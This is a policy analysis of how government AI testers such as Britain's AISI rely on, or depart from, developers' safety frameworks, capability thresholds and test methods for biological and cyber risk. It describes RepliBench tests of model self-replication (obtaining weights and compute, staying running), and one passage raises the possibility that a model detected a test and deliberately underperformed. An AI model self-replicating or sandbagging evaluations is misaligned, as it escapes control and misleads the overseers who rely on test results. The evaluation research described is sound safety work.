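# Government AI testers and the risk thresholds and test methods written by AI developers

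## Background: company safety frameworks and state testing bodies

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Since 2023 they have also published documents that set out which abilities worry them and how much ability is too much. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to write and publish such documents, as Anthropic (2026) noted with approval. Governments now test the same models, and their tests can therefore rest on definitions written by the company whose model they are testing. Whether that is a problem depends largely on what the government took from the company and what it wrote itself.

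### Safety frameworks and state testers

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model at ASL-2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but only unreliably or with no information beyond what a search engine could find. A model at ASL-3 substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows a low level of autonomy. Anthropic committed not to deploy an ASL-3 model if it still posed any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse when attacked by experts. The commitment was voluntary, and Anthropic's own board approves changes to it.

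A state tester is a government body that tests AI models itself or has others test them. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two reasons for having a state tester. Companies ran most tests of advanced models internally, where no outsider could verify the results, and some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The paper named four areas for early work: abilities useful to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. It also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and bears no responsibility for decisions to release one.

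### The five layers of a test

Anyone who tests a model for danger needs a list of hazards, a threat model, a capability threshold, a test, and a decision rule. A state tester could take any one of these from a developer and write the other four. Anthropic's work on the risk of biological weapons, particularly its release of the model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shows how the five fit together.

The list of hazards names the kinds of harm worth testing for. Biological weapons are on Anthropic's list, and eleven of the twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, cover them in some form. A government that also lists biological weapons has borrowed very little, if anything, from the companies.

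A threat model explains who could cause the harm, and by what steps. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sketched one for biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon, but few people have that expertise, and a model might supply it by guiding would-be terrorists through laboratory protocols in detail. This threat model focuses on novices, and one built around a well-funded state programme seeking a new pathogen would call for quite different tests.

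The capability threshold turns that story into a level of ability. Ho and Berg report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* that Anthropic's threshold concerned models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Because "significantly" has no number attached, someone has to set one before a test can determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

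Anthropic ran an uplift trial, which measures how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

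*Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the model's documentation, reports scores of 25% for the control group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, each with a margin of 13 percentage points either way. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Given those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or higher than 6, so the trial could not reliably establish whether the model was above or below the threshold.

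The decision rule determines what follows from such a result. Under Anthropic's policy, a model over the threshold needs ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Claude Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic applied the protections anyway. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who had basic scientific training. A government that used the same trial and threshold, but required protections only after a clear breach, would have allowed the model to be released without them.

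All five layers can change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The newest keeps the wording about basic technical backgrounds almost unchanged but separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones, and kept the ASL-3 protections. The test layer has been the least durable. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue that risk was low, but the results did not show that risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

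### From the first frameworks to the Seoul Commitments

Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for "originating and spearheading" this kind of policy. METR published its own description of such policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy. It wrote that a good policy should cover limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. METR also wrote that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation. It reworded that passage in October, after some readers worried that it did see them as a substitute.

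In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October. The same day, the UK government released its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out nine practices. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The government wanted companies to consult public authorities when setting thresholds, and to make them concrete enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. But it presented the practices as options rather than policy, and wrote that companies were best placed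 to judge which applied to them.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK's AI Safety Institute in October 2023, and its founding paper followed in November. By May 2024, according to the UK Government, the United States, Japan and Singapore had also launched institutes. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

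More company frameworks appeared in the same months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework before the Seoul summit the following May. Three developers therefore already had detailed frameworks when sixteen companies signed the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May.

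The Seoul Commitments are voluntary and let companies set their own risk thresholds. Each signatory undertook to publish a framework and to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It would explain how it chose them, check whether its models had breached them, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy a model at all. Governments have a smaller role, and the text gives them no veto over thresholds. Companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also take account of outside test results, as appropriate, and share with governments some of what they could not publish. They promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risk, "if at all".

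The next day, 27 countries and the European Union said in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that they would work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and that they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also undertook to promote credible external testing. Donelan said in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* that companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and that countries would together set those at which risks become severe.

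METR had three company safety frameworks when it first compared them in August 2024. By December 2025 it had twelve, nine of them with capability thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded that several signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had still published nothing. The thresholds also differ in ways that matter to anyone who might adopt one. The table compares four of the biological thresholds that METR collected.

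| Developer | Whom the model helps | To do what | Baseline named in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon | None |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
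| Microsoft ("High") | Experts, or people with a STEM education | Develop and deliver a novel threat (experts) or a known one (others) | None |

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies set such thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often check them with private tests that outsiders cannot verify. It proposes a common minimum, but gives none for biological risk because the public evidence was too thin to calculate one.

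### Why resemblance does not prove adoption

If a state tester and a developer use similar thresholds, the state may have copied the developer, the developer may have copied the state, or both may have drawn on a third source. They may also have reached the same view from the same facts, which is plausible for a hazard that biologists were already writing about in 2023. Only the first case is adoption, meaning that the state took over something a developer wrote first.

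Publication dates are only a partial guide to who influenced whom. Anthropic's policy appeared a week before METR's description of the idea behind it, but Anthropic's own acknowledgement shows that Anthropic followed METR.

Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than a shared concern, provided that the shared detail is arbitrary. Any sensible analyst might worry about novices, but nothing in biology requires a comparison with the tools of 2021, so a government test with that baseline would almost certainly have taken it from OpenAI. Two neighbouring paragraphs of the Seoul ministers' statement draw on different sources. In the one on weapons, the ministers use terms from arms-control law, "non-state actors" and "means of delivery", and cite the chemical and biological weapons conventions and a UN Security Council resolution. In the next, they warn of "autonomous replication and adaptation",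 METR's 2023 term for a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Company frameworks cover both dangers, but the ministers could have written both paragraphs without drawing on them.

A citation shows that the writers knew the earlier document, but its weight as evidence of influence depends on who is citing. Anthropic counts the laws in California, New York and the EU among the successes of its policy, and a company has reason to see its own influence in a law. A legislature's account of its text's sources would be stronger evidence. Movement of staff or advisers between organisations shows only that an idea could have spread that way. For example, METR credits the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies. He also sat on the expert panel that reviewed the risk paper the UK Government (2023) issued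 two days before *Emerging processes*.

The British government's phrase "responsible capability scaling" closely resembles the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published five weeks earlier. The government may have borrowed the phrase from Anthropic, but the evidence fits a common source in METR at least as well. METR had been consulting several parties on the idea, and its September page links to a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling. The government said that it drew on research institutes, academia, companies and civil society. Anthropic then used the government's phrase as the heading of its reply. Anthropic also drew on a state source, modelling its safety levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, so an American agency that adopted them would be adopting a scheme partly derived from its own government's.

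### Capture or reasonable reliance

When a state has actually adopted a developer's work, this can be seen as either regulatory capture or reasonable reliance. In regulatory capture, the firm steers the public body's decisions towards its own interests and away from the public's. This can happen without bad faith, since a threshold that a company finds comfortable may become the official one because nobody in government has written another. The case for reasonable reliance is that developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who know how to run the tests, and a government that started from nothing would probably test later and worse.

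Capture and reliance would look different across the five layers. Capture would be clearest in the threshold and the decision rule, where a company's sales are at stake, and in a state that loosens its terms each time the company does. Reliance would look more like a state that borrows the company's hazards and methods, checks them against its own evidence, and changes what it finds too weak. In 2023, METR expected something closer to reliance. It thought that companies' experience would be immensely valuable to regulators, but that outsiders would "likely seek higher safety standards than developers have imposed on themselves".

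## What company thresholds say: the case of cyberattack capability

Three leading developers treat cyberattacks differently, so the effect of a government adopting a company's cyber threshold would depend heavily on which company it chose. OpenAI bases its threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its threshold on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had no cyber category since February 2026. All three positions are public, unlike the US government's cyber benchmark, which is classified.

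### Ability and added harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two cyber levels, High and Critical, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce in full. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by running whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Neither level requires anyone to estimate how much damage would follow.

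Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Testing whether a model can break into a practice network is therefore only part of deciding whether it crosses the threshold. Someone must also estimate who would use the model, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would cause.

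Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, but they point out that one model could cross the first and not the second. A model that could find and exploit flaws in common business software by itself would meet OpenAI's definition of High. But if criminals' main difficulty were laundering ransom payments rather than breaking in, the model might add little harm, and Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that it fell below its threshold.

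Neither threshold is ready for a tester to use, because neither company has said how to measure "reasonably hardened" or "severe scale". A state tester that adopted OpenAI's wording would first have to decide which targets count as reasonably hardened, and so would write part of the threshold itself. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, sets a more exact threshold. Its cyber tier starts at the point where a model solves, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not offer this as its recommended standard, but a state tester could test a model against it.

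Two models from April 2026 show how much differences between company thresholds can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten when Britain's AISI tested it, up from three of ten in an earlier AISI evaluation. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing under that policy.

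### How Anthropic deferred and then dropped its cyber category

Anthropic had considered a threshold for cyberattack capability. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it wrote that a model able to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and the safeguards required were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, without settling either. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, of 8 July 2026, still has no row for cyberattacks. Its four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

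In the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic explains the rewrite as a whole but does not mention cyberattacks. Its main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This explains why Anthropic stopped promising to meet its strictest standards alone, but not why it dropped cyberattacks from the list. A footnote may come closer to explaining that. In it, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and says it wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it prioritises most. Even a very expensive wave of ransomware might not be severe enough to qualify, but this is an inference that the introduction does not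 make.

Anthropic's voluntary scaling policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still manages cyber risk. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's law, covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic sorts cyber-related uses of its later model Fable 5 into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and that its safeguards respond differently to each. A government would have to choose carefully which document to base a test on, because the compliance framework has cyber tiers and the scaling policy does not.

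A government that tied a test to Anthropic's scaling policy would also be relying on a document it does not control. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a government might get no advance notice. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

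One of those revisions shows the difficulty, although it concerned biology. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that if its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons was taken "at face value", many models already gave the kind of significant help described. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so on 26 May, in version 3.3 of the policy, which it said would "better track the threat model of concern".

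The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one covers models that could replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic raised the ability a model needs to cross the threshold but lowered the amount of damage. The new threshold may well be better, since a threshold that many models cross is no use for identifying the dangerous ones. But a state tester that had copied the old wording and applied it literally would have found in April that many models crossed the threshold, and their developer would have disagreed.

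Anthropic has also changed its rule for when to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment. Anthropic now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it remains free to pause in other cases.

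Other companies have revised their cyber thresholds with less explanation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared successive versions from Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0, in September 2025, merged them into the single one described above. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public text without changing what it does internally. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standard unless it gives its reasons, as they credit Anthropic with doing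 for its version 3.

A government could avoid some of this by adopting a dated version instead of whichever one is current. It would then control when changes took effect, but it would also have to notice when the old text stopped making sense. A government that had adopted Anthropic's version 2.2 would still have had no usable cyber threshold, only a statement that one was not yet clear.

### A common threshold based on expected harm

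Anterola and colleagues try to put the companies' thresholds on one scale, so that outsiders can compare and audit them. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities: the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They do this once for a world with the model and once for a world without AI, and subtract the second result from the first. Then they scale the answer by how openly the company releases the model:

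Added harm = release multiplier × [(attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)]

In an invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year on one type of target, and each success costs $1 million. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. With the model, 3% succeed and the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model adds $100 million. If the company uses controls that cut the added harm to a fifth of what ordinary public access would cause, the release multiplier is 0.2 and the added harm is $20 million.

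| Input | Value in the illustration | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | Police, insurers and surveys of victims |
| Success rate without AI | 2% | Records of past breaches |
| Success rate with AI | 3% | A state tester or developer using practice networks, plus expert judgement |
| Harm per success | $1 million | Insurers and economists |
| Release multiplier | 0.2 | The developer, ideally with an independent audit |
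| Tolerable added harm | None given | A legislature, a regulator or the developer |

All of these involve judgement, even those based on data. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2024, but the global estimate that Anterola and colleagues use is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The success rate with AI is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe it before release. If the rate in the illustration were 2.5% rather than 3%, the added harm would halve, and a test of ten attempts could not distinguish the two rates.

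The paper divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from phishing to the compromise of national systems. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of them successful, at $4 million per success, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of them successful, for another $12 billion. The 60% comes directly from the six completions in ten on the simulated network, so the paper uses a few runs on one practice range to estimate how often attacks on real companies would succeed.

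The calculation also counts only the extra attempts, whereas the general formula would include any improvement in attacks criminals would have made anyway. If all 55,000 attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm in this category would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion.

Across all ten types, the paper's total for public access to such a model is $67.9 billion a year. The result depends heavily on the form of release:

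| Form of release | Multiplier, depending on the attacker's skill | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, an amount taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is imprecise, because the law counts damage from a single incident and they add up the damage from a year of mostly small incidents.

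The multipliers affect the total far more than the model's ability does. Moving from open download to vetted customers cuts the total by a factor of more than 400. Replacing Mythos Preview with a model that never completes the simulated attack lowers the public-access figure only from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from phishing, commodity malware and other relatively low-skill crime. Yet the multipliers are guesses, and the paper cites no source for them. Measuring them would require knowing how often false customers pass identity checks, how often users get round the safeguards, and how often thieves take over accounts. The developer would hold much of that information, so a government could write its own formula and still depend on the company for the number that affects the result most.

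The figures also exclude any help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even if defensive AI cancelled all the added low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the total stays above $1 billion across the range of estimates for global cybercrime. However, this is a fairly weak test of a threshold, because the same method gives about fifty times the reference amount for a model with no completed attacks.

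Under their proposed minimum threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the 32-step attack at all with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. No model released before 2026 had done this. The threshold does not depend on the dollar figures, but it needs a fixed token budget because models do better when they can process more text. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

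To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they name, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail. The threshold therefore becomes easier to meet as the number of attempts grows. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have about a 40% chance of meeting it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. If a state tester adopted this threshold but let the developer choose the number of attempts, the developer would still control how strict it was.

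### Why the method gives no figure for biology

The companies' lower biological thresholds are worded more alike than their cyber thresholds, but similar wording does not provide any of the numbers that the formula needs.

Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and correct them. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts who estimate the number of attempts per year, the success rate of a complete attack or the number of casualties have no records to check those estimates against.

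The success probability is also difficult to estimate because existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, where models already score very well. The paper divides an attack into six stages (planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evading detection) and multiplies the chances of success at each. The overall chance can't exceed the chance at the hardest stage, so if a later stage had a 1% chance of success, the overall chance would be at most 1% even if planning were certain to succeed. The later stages depend more on physical materials and hands-on skill, and none of the tests the paper considers measures delivery specifically. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation and biological design tools are weakening the later barriers, so these barriers may not remain reassuring.

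Anthropic's uplift trials come closer to covering the whole process, but others cannot replicate them. The results are also noisy. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than the older Opus 4.5. The difference might be due to chance, or the newer model might have detected the test and performed below its ability.

The paper proposes that panels of biosecurity, weapons and biodefence experts put a figure on how much a model helps at each stage, with explicit ranges of uncertainty. The threshold would depend on gains at the difficult physical stages. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. If the method works, its estimates will depend heavily on who chooses the experts, because past attacks could not show whether a panel had been too cautious or too relaxed.

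### Tolerable risk in twelve company frameworks

Even with a perfect estimate of added harm, a government could not know whether to act until someone decided how much harm is tolerable. Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI looked for that decision in twelve company frameworks, in a study that first appeared in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A criterion scored 0% if the company did not mention it and 100% if the company met it to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

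Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best practice at any company for each criterion would have scored 54%. On risk analysis, which includes tolerances and thresholds, it would have scored only 39%, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a government could not solve the problem by picking the best company document.

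No company expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, which the expected-harm formula would need. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but gave no probability that it would accept. xAI's figures for misuse were more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's financial threshold is thus at least a hundred times xAI's.

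One criterion was whether companies consult the public or seek guidance from regulators, where available, about how much risk is tolerable. Eleven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums. The study graded only what the frameworks contained, so companies may have held such consultations in private. Some companies were more willing to inform governments than to seek their guidance. Anthropic scored 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies, partly because it promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections above ASL-2.

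SaferAI is not a neutral judge of everything it scored. It helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. It also developed the quantitative method that Anterola and colleagues adapted, so it is unsurprising that it marked companies down for giving few numbers. Stelling and colleagues disclose the work for G42 and warn that their scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, so governments cannot use the ranking to decide which company's threshold to adopt.

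## The UK AI Security Institute's risk models and tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its own threat models and has built many of its own tests. But it does not appear to have published a capability threshold, or a rule for what should happen when a model does well on a test. For some purposes, it measures models against standards that the models' developers wrote.

### How AISI chose its hazards

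According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the British government published a discussion paper before the Bletchley summit that named three areas of risk: misuse, effects on society, and autonomous systems. AISI started with these three and added tests of safeguards. Within misuse, it concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. AISI set its priorities after talking to industry and academia, so companies had some say in them.

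In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, AISI said it looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm and favoured areas where government has special expertise or where it would not duplicate others' work. By May 2025 it had six areas, listed in *Our Research Agenda*: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Dual-use science covers the chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon.

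The institute's focus on cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems closely matches companies' own concerns. METR gives biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research as examples of what company thresholds cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry's own account of its testing, has a similar list. The similarity is weak evidence that one side borrowed from the other, since anyone listing the worst things an AI model might do would probably include these risks.

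AISI's other three areas have no counterpart among METR's examples. They mostly concern harm that builds up across many users, which a threshold for catastrophe would miss. In one early test, AISI asked a model to suggest careers for a teenager interested in French and history. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told that the teenager's parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told that they were less affluent. In early 2026, AISI published a method for measuring how much models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

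### Threat models written with security agencies

AISI depends least on developers for its threat models. For cyberattacks, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other government experts to identify scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm. It then defines the abilities a model would need in each scenario and tries to work out how much expertise an attacker would need to draw them out. For crime, it develops threat models with the Home Office, police and national security staff, and looks for cases where a model offers much more than the internet or dark web already does.

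For autonomous systems, AISI uses techniques from older industries, including fault tree analysis. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use it to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AISI similarly breaks a dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds a test for each. Developers contribute to this work through regular talks with AISI about the controls they have now and expect to have later.

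RepliBench is AISI's set of tests for self-replication. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and computing power, install itself on the new computers and stay running. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at early steps such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to install themselves and stay running. A model has to complete every step to replicate, so the 60% average is a poor guide to its chance of completing the whole sequence. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

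Outsiders can check only some of this work. AISI says detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Its research agenda leaves out the details of its work on dual-use science, so outsiders cannot compare its biological threat model with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### The thresholds AISI planned to write

In October 2024, AISI described how it hoped to derive capability thresholds from threat models. It would map the pathways from a model's abilities to real harm, such as from coding skill to an attack on critical infrastructure. It would then identify thresholds along those pathways, such as an ability that removes a barrier that now hinders malicious people. Eventually each threshold would have its own evaluations, and AISI would "clearly define in advance" which results counted as crossing it. Crossing a threshold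 should trigger action to reduce the risk.

Defining the decisive results in advance matters because inconvenient results are easy to explain away afterwards. If Anthropic had done this, it would have had to justify its 2026 rewriting of the novel-weapons threshold against those results.

More than two years after AISI described this plan, there is no sign that it has published any such threshold. In its research agenda, AISI explains how it links abilities to scenarios but does not give the level at which an ability becomes unacceptable. In its December 2025 trends report, it mostly compares models with human experts and earlier models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about the UK as a whole, putting missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps.

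AISI may have private thresholds. These could help it decide when to warn ministers, but Parliament and the public could not tell when a model had crossed one.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides direct evidence that AISI uses company thresholds for chemistry and biology. AISI wrote there that it continues to assess models "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", which is adoption in the strict sense. AISI can still disagree with a company by running its own tests and concluding that a model has crossed a threshold the company thinks it has not. But these tests can't show whether the threshold itself is too high.

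AISI has also tried to make company frameworks work better. In September 2024, it announced an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers to speed up the design and use of these frameworks. In February 2025, it published papers on how developers could carry out the plans in their frameworks using safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In its 2024 plan, AISI had said that testers and companies needed a shared standard for thresholds, so it probably never expected to write the thresholds alone.

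### How AISI tests models

AISI's cheapest tests are automated question sets. It has a private set for chemistry and another for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Another language model marks the answers using a rubric written by experts. People with relevant PhDs score roughly 40–50%, and AISI found that by 2025 the best models beat their score by up to 60%. These results do not show that a novice could use a model's knowledge, and AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge had the same limitation.

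Agent tasks require a model to act over many steps, using software tools that the tester provides. Many of the cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer system and find hidden text. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model directly. They may ask for help with defined steps in a crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Expert red teaming is more realistic but takes much longer, and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

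In one of AISI's human uplift studies, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. AISI reported that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for participants with leading AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It has tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scale.

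The 4.7 is an odds ratio, which can sound larger than the change in people's chances of success. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%, so the group with AI would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would make the AI group only 1.65 times as likely to succeed. The 4.7 therefore cannot be compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, which is a ratio of average scores on a different task. AISI's study shows substantial uplift on one part of the work, but AISI has not said how much uplift would be too much.

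### Three tiers of testing

A company may give AISI only a short time with a model before release. In 2024, AISI described a pilot scheme in which it uses quick tests to decide whether to run slower ones.

| Tier | Main methods | Time needed | When AISI would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | To find possible concerns quickly |
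| 2 | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier models |
| 3 | Full expert red teaming, sometimes uplift studies | Several weeks | After a large jump in ability or a worrying Tier 2 result |

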